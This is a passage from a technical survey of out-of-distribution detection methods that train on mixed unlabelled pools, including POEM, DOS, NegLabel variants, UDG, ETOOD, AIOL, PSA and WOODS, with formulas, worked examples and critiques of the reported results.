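Ming and colleagues object that ATOM relies on a single estimate of the boundary, which may be wrong early in training. Their method, POEM (Posterior Sampling-based Outlier Mining), keeps a probability distribution over possible boundaries. It models an image's outlier logit as w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the network's internal feature vector and w is a weight vector. An image with a logit of zero is on the boundary.

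At the start of each epoch, POEM draws one w at random from the current distribution. It then gives each of 400,000 pool images the boundary score −|w·φ(x)| and trains on the 50,000 highest-scoring ones with the energy loss. Finally, it updates the distribution by Bayesian linear regression on recent features, with a target logit of 3 for pool images and −3 for labelled ones. If Φ holds these features as columns and y their targets, the new distribution of w is Gaussian, with

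covariance C = (ΦΦᵀ/σ² + Σ⁻¹)⁻¹ and mean CΦy/σ²

where σ² is the assumed noise in the targets and Σ is the covariance before any data. Because w changes from epoch to epoch, the network sees outliers near several plausible boundaries. This approach, called Thompson sampling, comes from research on choosing between uncertain options.

With ImageNet-RC as the pool, POEM had an average FPR95 of 15.14% on CIFAR-100, compared with 19.25% for the energy loss with random outliers. Tripling the number of random outliers barely helped (19.19%). Part of POEM's advantage over ATOM's selection (19.96%) came from the energy loss, since POEM had 17.11% with ATOM's loss. Training took about 10 hours instead of 5.

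The boundary score partly protects against selecting ID images. A pool image with a logit of −3, which the model confidently classifies as ID, gets the same low score as an obvious outlier with a logit of 3. POEM therefore avoids selecting the most ID-like images without needing a quantile.

This protection can fail because the regression treats every pool image that POEM selects as an outlier. Suppose the model can't distinguish the cats in the pool from the labelled cats, and the regression uses equally many selected and labelled images. If a fraction s of the selected images are ID, the average target for ID images is (−3 + 3s)/(1 + s), which rises from −3 at s = 0 to −1 at s = 0.5. The ID images then move towards the boundary, where POEM is more likely to select them in the next epoch.

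### DOS: one hard image from each cluster

Both methods can pick many images of the same kind. In *DOS*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) divided a pool into six clusters and found that selecting the hardest images took nearly twice as many from one cluster as from another. Their method, Diverse Outlier Sampling, takes a batch of candidates, scales each feature vector to length one and groups the vectors with K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. It then trains on the hardest image from each cluster. The number of clusters equals the number of labelled images in the batch, which is 64 in the experiments. Scaling matters because confident predictions tend to have longer feature vectors, which would otherwise dominate the clustering.

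Jiang and colleagues compared three ways of selecting images with the same K + 1 loss. The average FPR95 values were:

| Known classes | Pool | Random | Hardest | DOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 300K Random Images | 39.9% | 50.2% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 7.6% | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | The other 990 | 28.5% | 52.6% | 20.7% |

In the first row, the hardest images did much worse than random ones, as expected if the pool were contaminated. They did even worse with the energy loss, where the FPR95 was 84.68% and the AUROC was 52.44%, close to chance. But the hardest images also failed in the third row, where the class names rule out any overlap. Jiang and colleagues blame a lack of variety, which could therefore explain the first row as well. On the 300K pool, POEM scored 55.7%, worse than ordinary outlier exposure (47.1%). Jiang and colleagues attribute the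 weaker results on this pool to its small size.

DOS limits the damage from ID images when they fall into a few clusters. If the ID images in a batch occupy 10 of the 64 clusters, at most 10 of the 64 selected images are ID, whereas selecting the 64 hardest images regardless of cluster could return only ID images. But within a mixed cluster, DOS will usually select an ID image because it looks hardest. If most of the pool is ID, nearly every cluster contains ID images and the limit no longer helps.

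None of the three papers tests its method on a pool with a known number of ID images mixed in, and later tests of this kind are hard to find. Fukuda and Aizawa do use such pools, but they compare their truncated loss mainly with plain outlier exposure and WOODS. It is therefore unclear how fast mining deteriorates as the OOD share falls.

### Debiased negative mining: the same problem with words

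A similar problem arises for detectors that use a pool of words instead of images. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, turns both images and phrases into vectors, and a photograph's vector is usually close to that of a phrase describing it. A detector can therefore compare an image with the names of the known classes and with "negative labels", words that stand for everything else. NegLabel, the best-known method of this kind, uses the score

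S(x) = Σ_known exp h(x, y) / ( Σ_known exp h(x, y) + Σ_negative exp h(x, y) )

where h is the cosine similarity between image and label, divided by 0.01. It needs no training. Its negative labels are the 15% of nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database, that are least similar to the known labels.

NegLabel thus does the opposite of mining and selects the words furthest from the known classes, but the negative labels can still include known content. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) shows a photograph of a daisy that CSP, a successor of NegLabel, rejects because "blue-eyed african daisy" is among the negative labels. The value of h is 31.9 for "daisy" and 34.8 for the negative label, so after exponentiation the negative label counts 18 times as much.

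Ansari and colleagues remove such words by asking a language model whether each negative label is a proper noun and whether it is a subcategory of any of the ten most similar known labels. *NegAS* (2026), a method for detecting objects within images, uses a language model to write the negative labels. NegAS then keeps those that look similar to the known objects but differ in meaning, to try to get labels that are both informative and clean.

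Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, leave the known words in and correct for them statistically. They apply the Huber model to the vocabulary:

P_words = τ · P_known + (1 − τ) · P_unknown

Here τ is the share of known labels, so it corresponds to 1 − π. Solving for the unknown part gives P_unknown = (P_words − τ · P_known) / (1 − τ). An average over unknown words therefore follows from two averages that are easier to estimate. Write A for the average of exp h over the vocabulary, B for its average over known labels, and S_K for its sum over the K class names. The score becomes

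S(x) = c · S_K / ( c · S_K + A − τ · B ), with c = (1 − τ) / λ

where λ is normally the number of vocabulary words in the average. If A = 6, B = 10 and τ = 0.5, the estimated average over unknown words is (6 − 5) / 0.5 = 2. With τ = 0.3 it is about 4.3. With τ = 0.7 it is −3.3, which is impossible for an average of exponentials.

To compute A, Peng and colleagues take the 12,000 WordNet words whose vectors have the closest neighbours, which they consider the most representative. For B, they add a little random noise to the vector of each class name. They split the words into 100 groups and average the score over the groups. They set τ to 0.5 instead of estimating it, because the usual methods need labelled training data.

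On ImageNet-1K, the average FPR95 fell from 25.40% with NegLabel to 22.37%, and AUROC rose from 94.21% to 94.52%. The method also did better with two other word lists, including one of common English words, where FPR95 fell from 48.06% to 42.78%.

Peng and colleagues found that the results were stable over a wide range of τ. The formula suggests why. The noise changes each exponential by only about 10%, so B is close to S_K / K. With that substitution, the score for one group of words is

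S(x) = c · R / ( 1 + (c − τ/K) · R ), with R = S_K / A

For 1,000 classes and groups of 120 words (λ = 120), this increases with R for any τ below about 0.89. Changing τ then leaves the images in the same order, so AUROC and FPR95 don't change. τ can affect them only through the noise and the averaging over groups. Most of the gain over NegLabel therefore probably comes from choosing different words, but the main comparisons change the words and the subtraction together. The subtraction also can't do much about African daisies, because B contains only near-copies of the word "daisy".

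Peng and colleagues prove that the error from using finite samples shrinks as the samples grow, but their bound contains the factor e^{3κ/2}, where κ multiplies the cosine similarity. The paper gives κ as 0.01, but multiplying by 0.01 would make all the exponentials almost equal. Dividing by 0.01 instead means κ = 100, which makes the factor about 10⁶⁵, so the bound guarantees nothing in practice. The proof also assumes random samples of known labels and vocabulary words, not noisy copies and words from dense regions.

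The test sets also contain ID images. Ansari and colleagues cite a manual check in which 59.5% of the images sampled from Places and 25.6% of those from Textures belonged to an ImageNet-1K class. They found 26.2% in SUN, which, like Places, is a collection of scene photographs. If those shares hold for the full test sets, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of ID images would have a measured FPR95 of about 57% on Places. NegLabel has 35.59% there and the debiased score 32.13%, so both must be rejecting many images of known classes. Almost all of the average improvement comes from Places, Textures and SUN. On iNaturalist, where only 2.5% of the sampled images were ID, FPR95 fell from 1.91% to 1.78%.

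*In or Out?* (2023) reports that removing images with known objects from common test sets cut the measured false positive rate by more than half in some cases. Leaving them in penalises better detectors, which are more likely to recognise a known object in the background. Ansari and colleagues therefore used four cleaner test sets, on which the average FPR95 was 35.11% for NegLabel, 34.47% for CSP and 30.12% for their own method. Their method also includes a new score for images that match several labels, so the word filter accounts for only part of the improvement.

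## Mixed-pool benchmarks from 2021 and sorting the pool by clustering

Known classes also appear in the OOD test sets for ordinary image classifiers. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) objected to treating one dataset as ID and other datasets as entirely OOD. A popular test paired CIFAR-10 with Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Six of those classes are dog breeds, and CIFAR-10 has a dog class, so the test counted it as an error when a detector accepted a golden retriever as ID.

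Their benchmark, SC-OOD, sorts the test images by content. They moved matching classes to the ID side, then searched the other classes for stray known objects, such as a dog in a bucket. Three of the six OOD test sets changed:

| Test set | Images | ID for CIFAR-10 | ID for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10,000 | 1,207 | 2,502 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 10,000 | 2 | 2,429 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 36,500 | 1,305 | 2,727 |

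On the old Tiny-ImageNet test, about 1,200 of the 10,000 images labeled OOD showed ID classes such as dogs, cats and cars. A perfect detector that accepts 95% of ID images would therefore have had a measured FPR95 of about 11%. Published detectors had far lower rates. ODIN, a refinement of the softmax score, had 0.46%, which means it accepted 46 of the 10,000 images, so it must have rejected nearly all the dogs, cats and cars.

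*In or Out?* showed that ID images in an OOD test set lower the score of a detector that judges by content. They can also inflate the score of a detector that recognises which dataset an image came from.

### How much of the old performance came from image processing

Yang and colleagues changed the Tiny-ImageNet test in three steps and recorded the FPR95 after each. MCD, in the last row, trains two classifiers to disagree on pool images.

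| Detector | Original test | Validation images instead | Smoother resizing | Relabelled by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.46% | 14.3% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Energy score | 1.56% | 22.8% | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| MCD | 0.01% | 59.1% | 61.5% | 68.6% |

Relabelling, which gives the benchmark its name, accounted for only 5 to 7 points of the collapse. Most of it came earlier, from removing a resizing artifact. A crude resizing method had left the old test images grainy, and detectors could identify them by the grain without using their content.

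Relabelling raised the error, even though it took known objects out of the OOD set, because SC-OOD adds those images to the ID set instead of discarding them. The threshold must then accept 95% of a set that includes Tiny-ImageNet's dogs, which the network scores as less familiar than CIFAR-10's. This lowers the threshold and lets more outliers through.

SC-OOD uses the 100,000 Tiny-ImageNet training images, without their labels, as a mixed pool for training. If these images have the same make-up as the test images, about 12% are ID for CIFAR-10 and 25% for CIFAR-100, so π is roughly 0.88 and 0.75, respectively. The pool matches one of the six test sets but not the other five. Because the pool is mostly outliers for both datasets, SC-OOD is a poor guide to deployment logs where known classes dominate.

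### Unsupervised dual grouping

Yang and colleagues' own method, unsupervised dual grouping (UDG), tries to find the ID images in the pool and put them to use. DOS later used K-means to vary its selection of outliers, but in UDG the clusters decide whether an image is an outlier in the first place. Every epoch has four steps:

1. Compute the network's features for all labelled and pool images, and divide the images into K groups with K-means. For CIFAR-10, K is 1,000.
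2. For each group and each class c, compute the purity: the number of labelled images of class c divided by the number of all images in the group.
3. If the purity exceeds 0.8, give every pool image in the group the label c and train on it as a labelled image.
4. Apply the outlier exposure loss to the rest of the pool.

The network also learns to predict each image's group number, an extra task intended to improve its features.

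With 50,000 labelled images and 100,000 pool images, the average group holds 150. Suppose one group has 130 labelled ships, 2 labelled airplanes and 18 pool images, of which 15 show ships and 3 show scorpions. (Yang and colleagues show a scorpion that was placed in a ship group.) The group's purity is 130/150, or 0.87, so all 18 pool images are labelled as ships. This helps with the 15 real ships, because the network is no longer trained to treat them as unknown. But the 3 scorpions are now foreign images in the labelled set, and the network is trained to classify them confidently as ships.

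From the second epoch on, the purity also counts the labels UDG assigned in the previous epoch. Suppose 20 more scorpions join the group because of the scorpions' new features. The original labels alone would give a purity of 130/170, or 0.76, and UDG would assign no new labels. With the 18 assigned labels, the purity is 148/170, or 0.87, and UDG labels the 20 scorpions as ships too. It can then add another 30 the same way, because 168/200 is 0.84, although only 65% of the group are ships with an original label. A group in which nearly every image counts as a ship can grow by almost a quarter per epoch and still pass the purity threshold.

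Yang and colleagues expect regrouping to undo such mistakes. UDG rebuilds the list of added images every epoch, so a scorpion that moves to another group becomes an outlier again. But the grouping depends on the network's features, and training has just pushed the scorpion's features towards those of ships, so it may stay grouped with them.

### Why the purity rule misses most ID images

The pool images count in the denominator of the purity. This is sensible because 10 labelled ships among 140 unlabelled pictures are weak evidence about the 140. But it also limits what UDG can recover, because a group made up entirely of ships fails the test if more than a fifth of them are pool images with no assigned label yet.

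Tiny-ImageNet's six dog breeds supply 3,000 pool images, and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 labelled dogs. If the features captured content perfectly and the dogs from both sources mixed evenly, every dog group would have a purity of 5,000/8,000, or 0.63, and UDG would treat all 3,000 pool dogs as outliers. It would also treat the three cat breeds as outliers, because their groups would have a purity of 0.77. UDG can therefore identify fewer ID images when the pool contains more of them.

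Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that UDG correctly labels fewer than 1% of the pool's ID images in each epoch. They attribute this to a difference in style. Tiny-ImageNet's dogs lie at different distances from the average CIFAR-10 dog than CIFAR-10's own dogs do, so K-means easily puts them in the wrong group.

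UDG nevertheless improved detection. With the softmax score, the average FPR95 over the six CIFAR-10 test sets was 58.27% without a pool and 50.53% with plain outlier exposure. Adding only the purity filter lowered it to 40.93%, and the grouping task lowered it further to 36.22%. The filter helped in this comparison, but so few of its labels were correct that it is hard to attribute the improvement to the ID images it recovered. It may have helped by removing some ID images from the outlier loss, even when it gave them the wrong class.

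The reported accuracies also suggest that the filter recovered little. SC-OOD measures accuracy on CIFAR-10's test images, both alone and combined with the 1,207 known images from Tiny-ImageNet, so accuracy on the 1,207 can be worked out by subtraction. It is about 72% without a pool, 68% with outlier exposure and 68% with UDG. If UDG had added many correctly labelled Tiny-ImageNet images to the training set, this figure should have risen.

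On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell only from 80.06% with outlier exposure to 75.45% with UDG. Average accuracy was 67.38% with UDG, compared with 69.51% with outlier exposure and 75.53% without a pool.

### ETOOD: clusters by optimal transport

Lu and colleagues keep the purity rule but replace K-means. They noticed that dog images from CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet have similar energy scores even though their distances from the class average differ, so their method, ETOOD, includes the energy score in the clustering.

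It uses optimal transport, a technique for moving given amounts from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. Each image is a source, with an amount proportional to its negative energy, and the destinations are 1,024 clusters that must all receive the same total. An additional output layer produces a table of estimates of how well each image fits each cluster. The Sinkhorn algorithm then alternately rescales the table's rows and columns until they match the required totals. Familiar images carry more weight and tend to gather in clusters of their own kind, while unfamiliar ones should spread over many clusters and be less likely to dominate any of them.

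ETOOD also trains the network to give two altered versions of the same image similar features. It scores test images with the "T-energy", which is the energy score computed at a high temperature.

The main result is an average FPR95 of 8.53% on CIFAR-10, against 36.22% for UDG. More than half of that gap comes from the new score, T-energy, which lowers UDG's FPR95 to 21.57%. With the score held fixed, replacing K-means with optimal transport cut FPR95 from 21.57% to 11.39%, and the altered-picture task accounted for the rest. (A second table in the same paper gives 10.21% for optimal transport alone.) Better clustering therefore seems to reduce FPR95 by about ten points.

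ETOOD recognized known classes in images from another source less accurately than UDG or a network trained without a pool. The same subtraction as before gives it an accuracy of about 55% on Tiny-ImageNet's images of those classes. On CIFAR-10's own test images, its accuracy was 94.66%, higher than UDG's.

The CIFAR-100 results need more caution. FPR95 fell from 75.45% to 41.05%, but nearly all of the improvement came from datasets other than CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 images, which look most like the labelled ones, ETOOD had an AUROC of 68.20%, compared with 78.95% for the ordinary energy score without any pool. On Tiny-ImageNet, the source of the pool, the paper reports an FPR95 of 1.95% and an AUROC of 90.28%. These two figures cannot both be right, because if 98.05% of the outliers score below 95% of the ID images, at least 93.1% of pairs of an outlier and an ID image are in the correct order,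 and the AUROC must be at least 93.1%.

Another successor, *Adaptive Hierarchical Graph Cut for Multi-granularity Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Easwaran and colleagues, 2024), also changes the clustering. It links each image to its nearest neighbours and cuts the weak links, which leaves clusters of similar images. It then repeats this on the clusters, so that tabby cats and Persian cats can end up together under "cat", and applies the same kind of purity threshold. Its FPR95 averages about 7.9% on the six CIFAR-10 test sets. But this paper, too, compares a temperature-scaled energy score with UDG's published softmax results, so the difference doesn't show how much the graph helps.

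### Adaptive in-out-aware learning: sorting by confidence

*Exploiting Mixed Unlabeled Data for Detecting Samples of Seen and Unseen Out-of-Distribution Classes* (Sun and Wang, 2022) sorts the pool by the network's confidence instead of by clustering. It uses only 100 labeled images per class. For CIFAR-10, the pool contains the other 49,000 training images plus outliers from another dataset, so π is known. It is about 0.51 with 50,000 ImageNet images and about 0.17 with 10,000 CIFAR-100 images.

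Raw confidence is a poor way to sort the pool because most values are close to one. Sun and Wang divide the logits by a temperature T, which they refit every epoch so that the confidence on ID validation images matches the accuracy. Suppose the winning logit in a two-class network leads by 8 for a labelled kind of cat and by 4 for an outlier. The confidences are 0.9997 and 0.982, only 0.02 apart. With T = 4, they become 0.88 and 0.73, and the gap grows to 0.15.

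The method, adaptive in-out-aware learning (AIOL), then fits two bell curves to the confidences of all pool images, one for ID images and one for outliers. It uses the average confidence of each group as a threshold. If the averages are 0.90 and 0.40, AIOL trains on images above 0.90 as ID, with their predicted class as the label, and on images below 0.40 as outliers. It leaves out the images in between, which make up about half the pool if the curves are roughly symmetrical. Because the thresholds are computed from the data, AIOL doesn't need a value for π. It starts sorting only in the last fifth of training, once the network is fairly reliable. Later methods fit the curves to the training loss instead of the confidences.

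With ImageNet in the pool, AIOL had an AUROC of 99.9% on matched outliers and an average of 96.9% on mismatched ones, compared with 69.6% and 70.7% for outlier exposure. At π = 0.17, with CIFAR-100 in the pool, AIOL still had 94.7% and 95.0%, while outlier exposure fell to 63.9% and 59.3%. Part of this advantage is unrelated to sorting, because AIOL also learns from altered copies of the unlabelled images, and outlier exposure had only 1,000 labelled images to learn the classes from.

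An ablation separates the two. Sun and Wang divided CIFAR-100 into 65 living classes as ID and 35 non-living ones as outliers, which gives a pool with π of about 0.40. The table shows the AUROC as they added one component after another:

| Training | Matched outliers | Mismatched outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 75.5% | 74.3% |
| + agreement between altered copies, T = 1 | 59.2% | 80.4% |
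| + adaptive temperature | 89.7% | 84.3% |
| + sorting into ID images and outliers | 96.6% | 83.6% |
| + stronger alterations and blended images | 97.7% | 88.9% |

Sorting added 6.9 points on the kinds of outlier in the pool and slightly lowered the score on the others. The temperature contributed more than the sorting, and the extra alterations accounted for the final gain on mismatched outliers.

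### Predictive sample assignment: a group for uncertain images

UDG and ETOOD must label every pool image as either ID or an outlier. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this causes too many mistakes, and they return to a middle group like AIOL's. Their method, PSA, sorts each image by its negative energy instead of using clusters.

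PSA first trains on labelled images for 30 epochs and records their scores. For CIFAR-10, it then treats a pool image as ID if it scores above the 90th percentile of the labelled images' scores, and as an outlier if it scores below the 30th. It leaves images in between out of that epoch's training. If the pool's ID images had the same score distribution as the labelled ones, 10% of them would join the ID group, 60% would be left out and 30% would be wrongly used as outliers. After 200 epochs, PSA trains a new network on the final groups.

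Peng and colleagues counted how many images PSA and ETOOD had sorted correctly by the end of training on CIFAR-10. Their counts and percentages allow an approximate reconstruction of where all 100,000 pool images went:

| Treated as | ETOOD: ID images | ETOOD: outliers | PSA: ID images | PSA: outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 2,400 | 14,400 | 1,900 | 500 |
| Outlier | 8,500 | 74,800 | 6,400 | 84,200 |
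| Uncertain | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 4,400 |

About 89% of the whole pool are outliers. The part that ETOOD treats as outliers is 89.8% outliers, so sorting barely made it cleaner. PSA reaches 92.9%, but it still uses more than half of the pool's ID images as outliers in training. The methods differ most in the top row, where ETOOD trained on about 14,400 outliers as if they belonged to known classes, and PSA on only about 500.

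With the softmax score, PSA had an average FPR95 of 13.06% on CIFAR-10, compared with 20.49% when it had no uncertain group for leaving out doubtful images. The uncertain group improved AUROC less, from 96.87% to 97.52%. Even without this group, PSA's FPR95 was close to the 22.79% that Peng and colleagues got when they reran ETOOD, so a plain energy threshold did about as well as optimal transport. PSA also benefited from a second round, which trains another network on the sorted images. Without it, FPR95 was 19.00%. The same second round made UDG and ETOOD worse on CIFAR-10, as would be expected if their groups contained more mistakes.

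Comparisons with the older published figures are less reliable. Lu and colleagues report 13.55% for ETOOD with the softmax score, which is almost the same as PSA's result, but the rerun gave 22.79%. Peng and colleagues' network scores 46.03% without a pool, twelve points better than the one in Yang and colleagues' experiments, so part of PSA's lead over UDG comes from the basic training. On CIFAR-100 with the softmax score, PSA had 60.37%, compared with 76.90% for the rerun of ETOOD.

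PSA's performance depends on its thresholds. With the upper threshold at the 90th percentile, any lower threshold from the 10th to the 50th gave an FPR95 between 13% and 16%. When Peng and colleagues moved the upper threshold to the 60th percentile and the lower one to the 10th, FPR95 rose to 85.33%, much worse than without a pool. They also tried ranking the pool by softmax confidence and taking fixed fractions as ID images and outliers, which gave an FPR95 of 18.58% over three runs, against 12.90% for PSA. The right fractions depend on the pool's share of OOD images, and all these tests used the same pool.

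### C-WOE: weights instead of groups

*C-WOE* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses clustering to reweight a wild pool, giving higher weights to probable outliers and lower ones to probable in-distribution images, and updates the weights during training. The weights can reflect uncertainty about an image, so uncertain images don't need a separate group. The paper reports better detection than earlier methods on real and simulated data and gives theoretical guarantees for the method.

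In the outlier exposure loss, such weights act like a change in the OOD share. If outliers have an average weight of w_out and ID images one of w_in, the effective share is

π′ = π · w_out / ( π · w_out + (1 − π) · w_in )

For example, if outliers get an average weight of 0.9 and ID images 0.3, a pool with π = 0.89 behaves like one with π = 0.96. At π = 0.1, the same weights raise the outliers' share of the weighted loss to only 0.25. To reach 0.9, the average outlier would need 81 times the weight of the average ID image.

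## Constrained training on a mixed pool from 2022

Clustering, confidence thresholds and weights are ways of finding the outliers in a pool before training on them. This search is unnecessary, at least in principle, because of an older result from statistics. In *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) proved that a detector can be trained on a clean ID sample and a mixed pool without knowing the pool's OOD share. In 2022, Katz-Samuels and colleagues built a training method for neural networks on this result.

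### Why no clean outliers are needed

Suppose a detector accepts a fraction a_in of ID images and a fraction a_out of outliers. Under the Huber model, the fraction of the pool it accepts is

a_pool = (1 − π) · a_in + π · a_out

Measuring a_out directly requires a set of known outliers, but a_pool is easy to measure on the pool and a_in on labelled images. If a_in stays fixed, the first term is constant, and any fall in a_pool must come from a fall in a_out. Training can therefore treat the whole pool as outliers and minimise the number of images accepted from it while holding a_in at, say, 95%.

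Take a pool of 10,000 images with π = 0.1, so 9,000 are ID and 1,000 are outliers.

| Detector | ID images accepted | Outliers accepted | Pool images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,550 (95%) | 400 (40%) | 8,950 |
| B | 8,550 (95%) | 100 (10%) | 8,650 |
| C | 8,100 (90%) | 400 (40%) | 8,500 |

The last column is enough to identify the better detector between A and B. C has the lowest total but catches no more outliers than A, so the constraint on ID images is essential. An upper limit on rejections is enough, because rejecting ID images also lowers the total, and the best solution therefore rejects the full 5% allowed.

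Small errors in the constraint matter a lot when outliers are rare. If a_in falls from 95% to 94%, the detector accepts 90 fewer pool images, the same change as if it had rejected 90 more of the 1,000 outliers. In general, a drop of ε in a_in can hide an error of (1 − π)ε/π in a_out.

Blanchard and colleagues also show that mixing preserves the order of the images. If an image is r times as common among the outliers as among ID images, it is (1 − π) + πr times as common in the pool as in the labelled set. This ratio grows with r for any π above zero, so an ideal classifier trained to tell pool images from labelled ones still ranks images correctly. At π = 0.1, the ratio is 1.3 for the blurry vehicles from the outlier exposure example, where r = 4, and 0.9 for an image that never occurs among the outliers. Outlier exposure could rank such a pair wrongly, because its score also depends on how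 certain the network is about the class. But the gap between the two ratios is only 0.4, compared with 4 for a clean pool, so estimation errors can more easily reverse the order.

At π = 0 the method fails completely, because the pool and the labelled set come from the same distribution. As a safeguard, Blanchard and colleagues propose adding a few artificial points spread evenly over the input space. If the pool has no real outliers, the detector then learns to reject regions where ID data is rare, as detectors trained on ID data alone do.

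They tested the idea on 18 small benchmark data sets, using simple density estimates instead of neural networks, and ranked five methods on each by AUROC. When half of the unlabelled sample was OOD, the average rank was 1.94 for their basic method and 4.28 for a detector trained on ID data alone. When a tenth was OOD, the ranks were 4.00 and 2.83, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the smallest data sets had fewer than ten outliers in the unlabelled sample.

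### WOODS: one objective and two constraints

WOODS, short for "Wild OOD detection sans Supervision", applies this idea to a network that must also classify. Katz-Samuels and colleagues state the training problem as follows:

- minimise the share of pool images accepted as ID,
- while rejecting at most a share α of the labelled images,
- and keeping the classification loss at or below τ.

They set α to 0.05 and τ to twice the loss of the classifier they start from.

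The detector uses the energy score and accepts an image if its energy is below zero. If all the logits of a ten-class network are equal, the energy is positive only when each logit is below about −2.3. To reject an image, the network therefore has to push all of its logits down.

A count of accepted images has no useful gradient, so WOODS replaces it with a sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1:

pool image: 1 / (1 + exp(w · E(x)))

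labelled image: 1 / (1 + exp(−w · E(x)))

The network learns the slope w. With w = 1, a pool image costs 0.95 at an energy of −3, 0.5 at zero and 0.05 at 3. For a labelled image the costs are reversed. (Katz-Samuels and colleagues print the opposite signs, which gives the same loss if w is negative.)

The two losses always add up to one for the same image, so the argument about acceptance rates still holds. The average loss on the pool's ID images is one minus the average labelled loss, so if the constraint fixes the labelled loss, those images contribute a constant. The logarithmic losses in outlier exposure don't add up to a constant.

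The sigmoid also levels off at very negative energies. With w = 1, its gradient with respect to the energy is about 0.0003 for a confidently recognised cat at −8 and 0.20 for an outlier at −1. Confidently recognised ID images in the pool therefore have little influence on training, much as they do under Fukuda and Aizawa's truncated loss.

The smooth constraint is stricter than the rule it replaces, so a detector can violate it while accepting every labelled image. A labelled image with an energy of −2 is accepted, but it counts as 0.12 in an average that must stay at or below 0.05. If all labelled images had the same energy and w were 1, that energy would have to be about −2.9 or lower to satisfy the constraint.

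### How training enforces the constraints

WOODS uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns a constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones. Write c₁ for the average labelled loss minus α, and c₂ for the classification loss minus τ. A positive value means a violation. The network minimises

pool loss + ψ(c₁; λ₁, β₁) + ψ(c₂; λ₂, β₂)

where ψ(c; λ, β) = λc + βc²/2 if λ + βc ≥ 0, and −λ²/(2β) otherwise. In the second case, the network meets the constraint comfortably and the penalty has no gradient. Each epoch has three steps:

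1. Train on batches of 128 labelled and 128 pool images.
2. Compute c₁ and c₂ on all labelled images. Raise each λ in proportion to the violation, or lower it if the network meets the constraint.
3. If a violation exceeds 0.05, multiply that constraint's β by 1.1 or 1.5.

For example, suppose that the labelled loss averages 0.08, so c₁ = 0.03, and that λ₁ = 1 and β₁ = 2. The labelled loss then has a weight of λ₁ + β₁c₁ = 1.06 in the gradient. If the step size for λ is 1, λ₁ rises to 1.03 and β₁ stays the same.

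The ID images in the pool train the network to reject ID images, with a total weight of 1 − π, which is 0.9 at π = 0.1. The net weight on accepting ID images is therefore 0.16. If λ₁ were only 0.5, the net weight would be negative and the network would start rejecting ID images. The labelled loss would then rise, and λ₁ would rise with it until the net weight was positive again. WOODS therefore adapts to the OOD share without estimating it, whereas outlier exposure and the energy loss use a weight fixed in advance.

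### What the guarantee requires

For a problem with two classes, Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

outlier loss ≤ best achievable loss + C · (ε_n + ε_m) / π

The best achievable loss is the loss that training could reach under the same constraints if both distributions were known exactly. C is a constant, and ε_n and ε_m are the errors from having only n labelled images and m pool images. The statistical bound that Blanchard and colleagues prove has the same factor of 1/π.

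The factor comes from the acceptance rates. In a pool of 10,000 images, an error of 50 in the number of accepted images equals 1% of the outliers when π = 0.5 but 10% when π = 0.05. Keeping the same bound at the lower share therefore requires both errors to be ten times smaller. For simple models, the errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this takes roughly 100 times the data. If 25,000 labelled images and 25,000 pool images are enough at π = 0.5, about 2.5 million of each are needed at π = 0.05. Collecting more pool images is not enough, because ε_n depends on the labelled set. This is a worst-case bound, and much less data may be enough in practice.

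The proof guarantees little for large networks. Both errors include a measure of how well the model can fit random labels, and a large network can fit them perfectly, so the errors need not shrink. If such a network memorised which set each image belongs to, as can happen in outlier exposure, it would meet both constraints with a pool loss near zero and still fail on new cats. Katz-Samuels and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that three things limit memorisation: a penalty on large weights, the need to classify at the same time, and fine-tuning from a trained classifier with a small learning rate.

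### The CIFAR mixing protocol

To imitate a deployed system, Katz-Samuels and colleagues split the CIFAR training set into two halves of 25,000 images. They keep the labels on one half, remove them from the other, and mix the unlabeled half with an outlier data set to form the pool. Each pool image in a batch is an outlier with probability π, so at π = 0.1 a batch of 128 has about 13 outliers. Changing π, the OOD share, changes how often outliers appear but not how many different ones there are.

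The matched setting uses 30% of an outlier data set, such as house numbers, for testing and divides the rest between training and validation. In the mismatched setting, the pool's outliers come from the 300K Random Images data set.

Tuning uses validation images already known to be outliers, which a real operator wouldn't have. Katz-Samuels and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to set each model to accept 95% of held-out ID images and then choose the model that accepts the fewest held-out pool images.

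Later papers copied this design. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024), which introduces an explicit filter for the pool, uses the same set-up, including the default π = 0.1. A later section covers the design's weaknesses.

These are the FPR95 values for CIFAR-100 with a matched pool at π = 0.1:

| Training | House numbers | Textures | Places365 | Average of five sets | Accuracy |
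|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool, energy score | 85.82% | 79.41% | 80.56% | 72.12% | 75.96% |
| Outlier exposure | 1.57% | 27.89% | 60.24% | 18.89% | 71.65% |
| Energy loss | 1.47% | 37.26% | 54.67% | 19.72% | 73.46% |
| WOODS | 0.52% | 17.92% | 37.90% | 11.53% | 74.79% |
| WOODS with a separate head | 0.12% | 9.12% | 29.58% | 7.80% | 75.22% |

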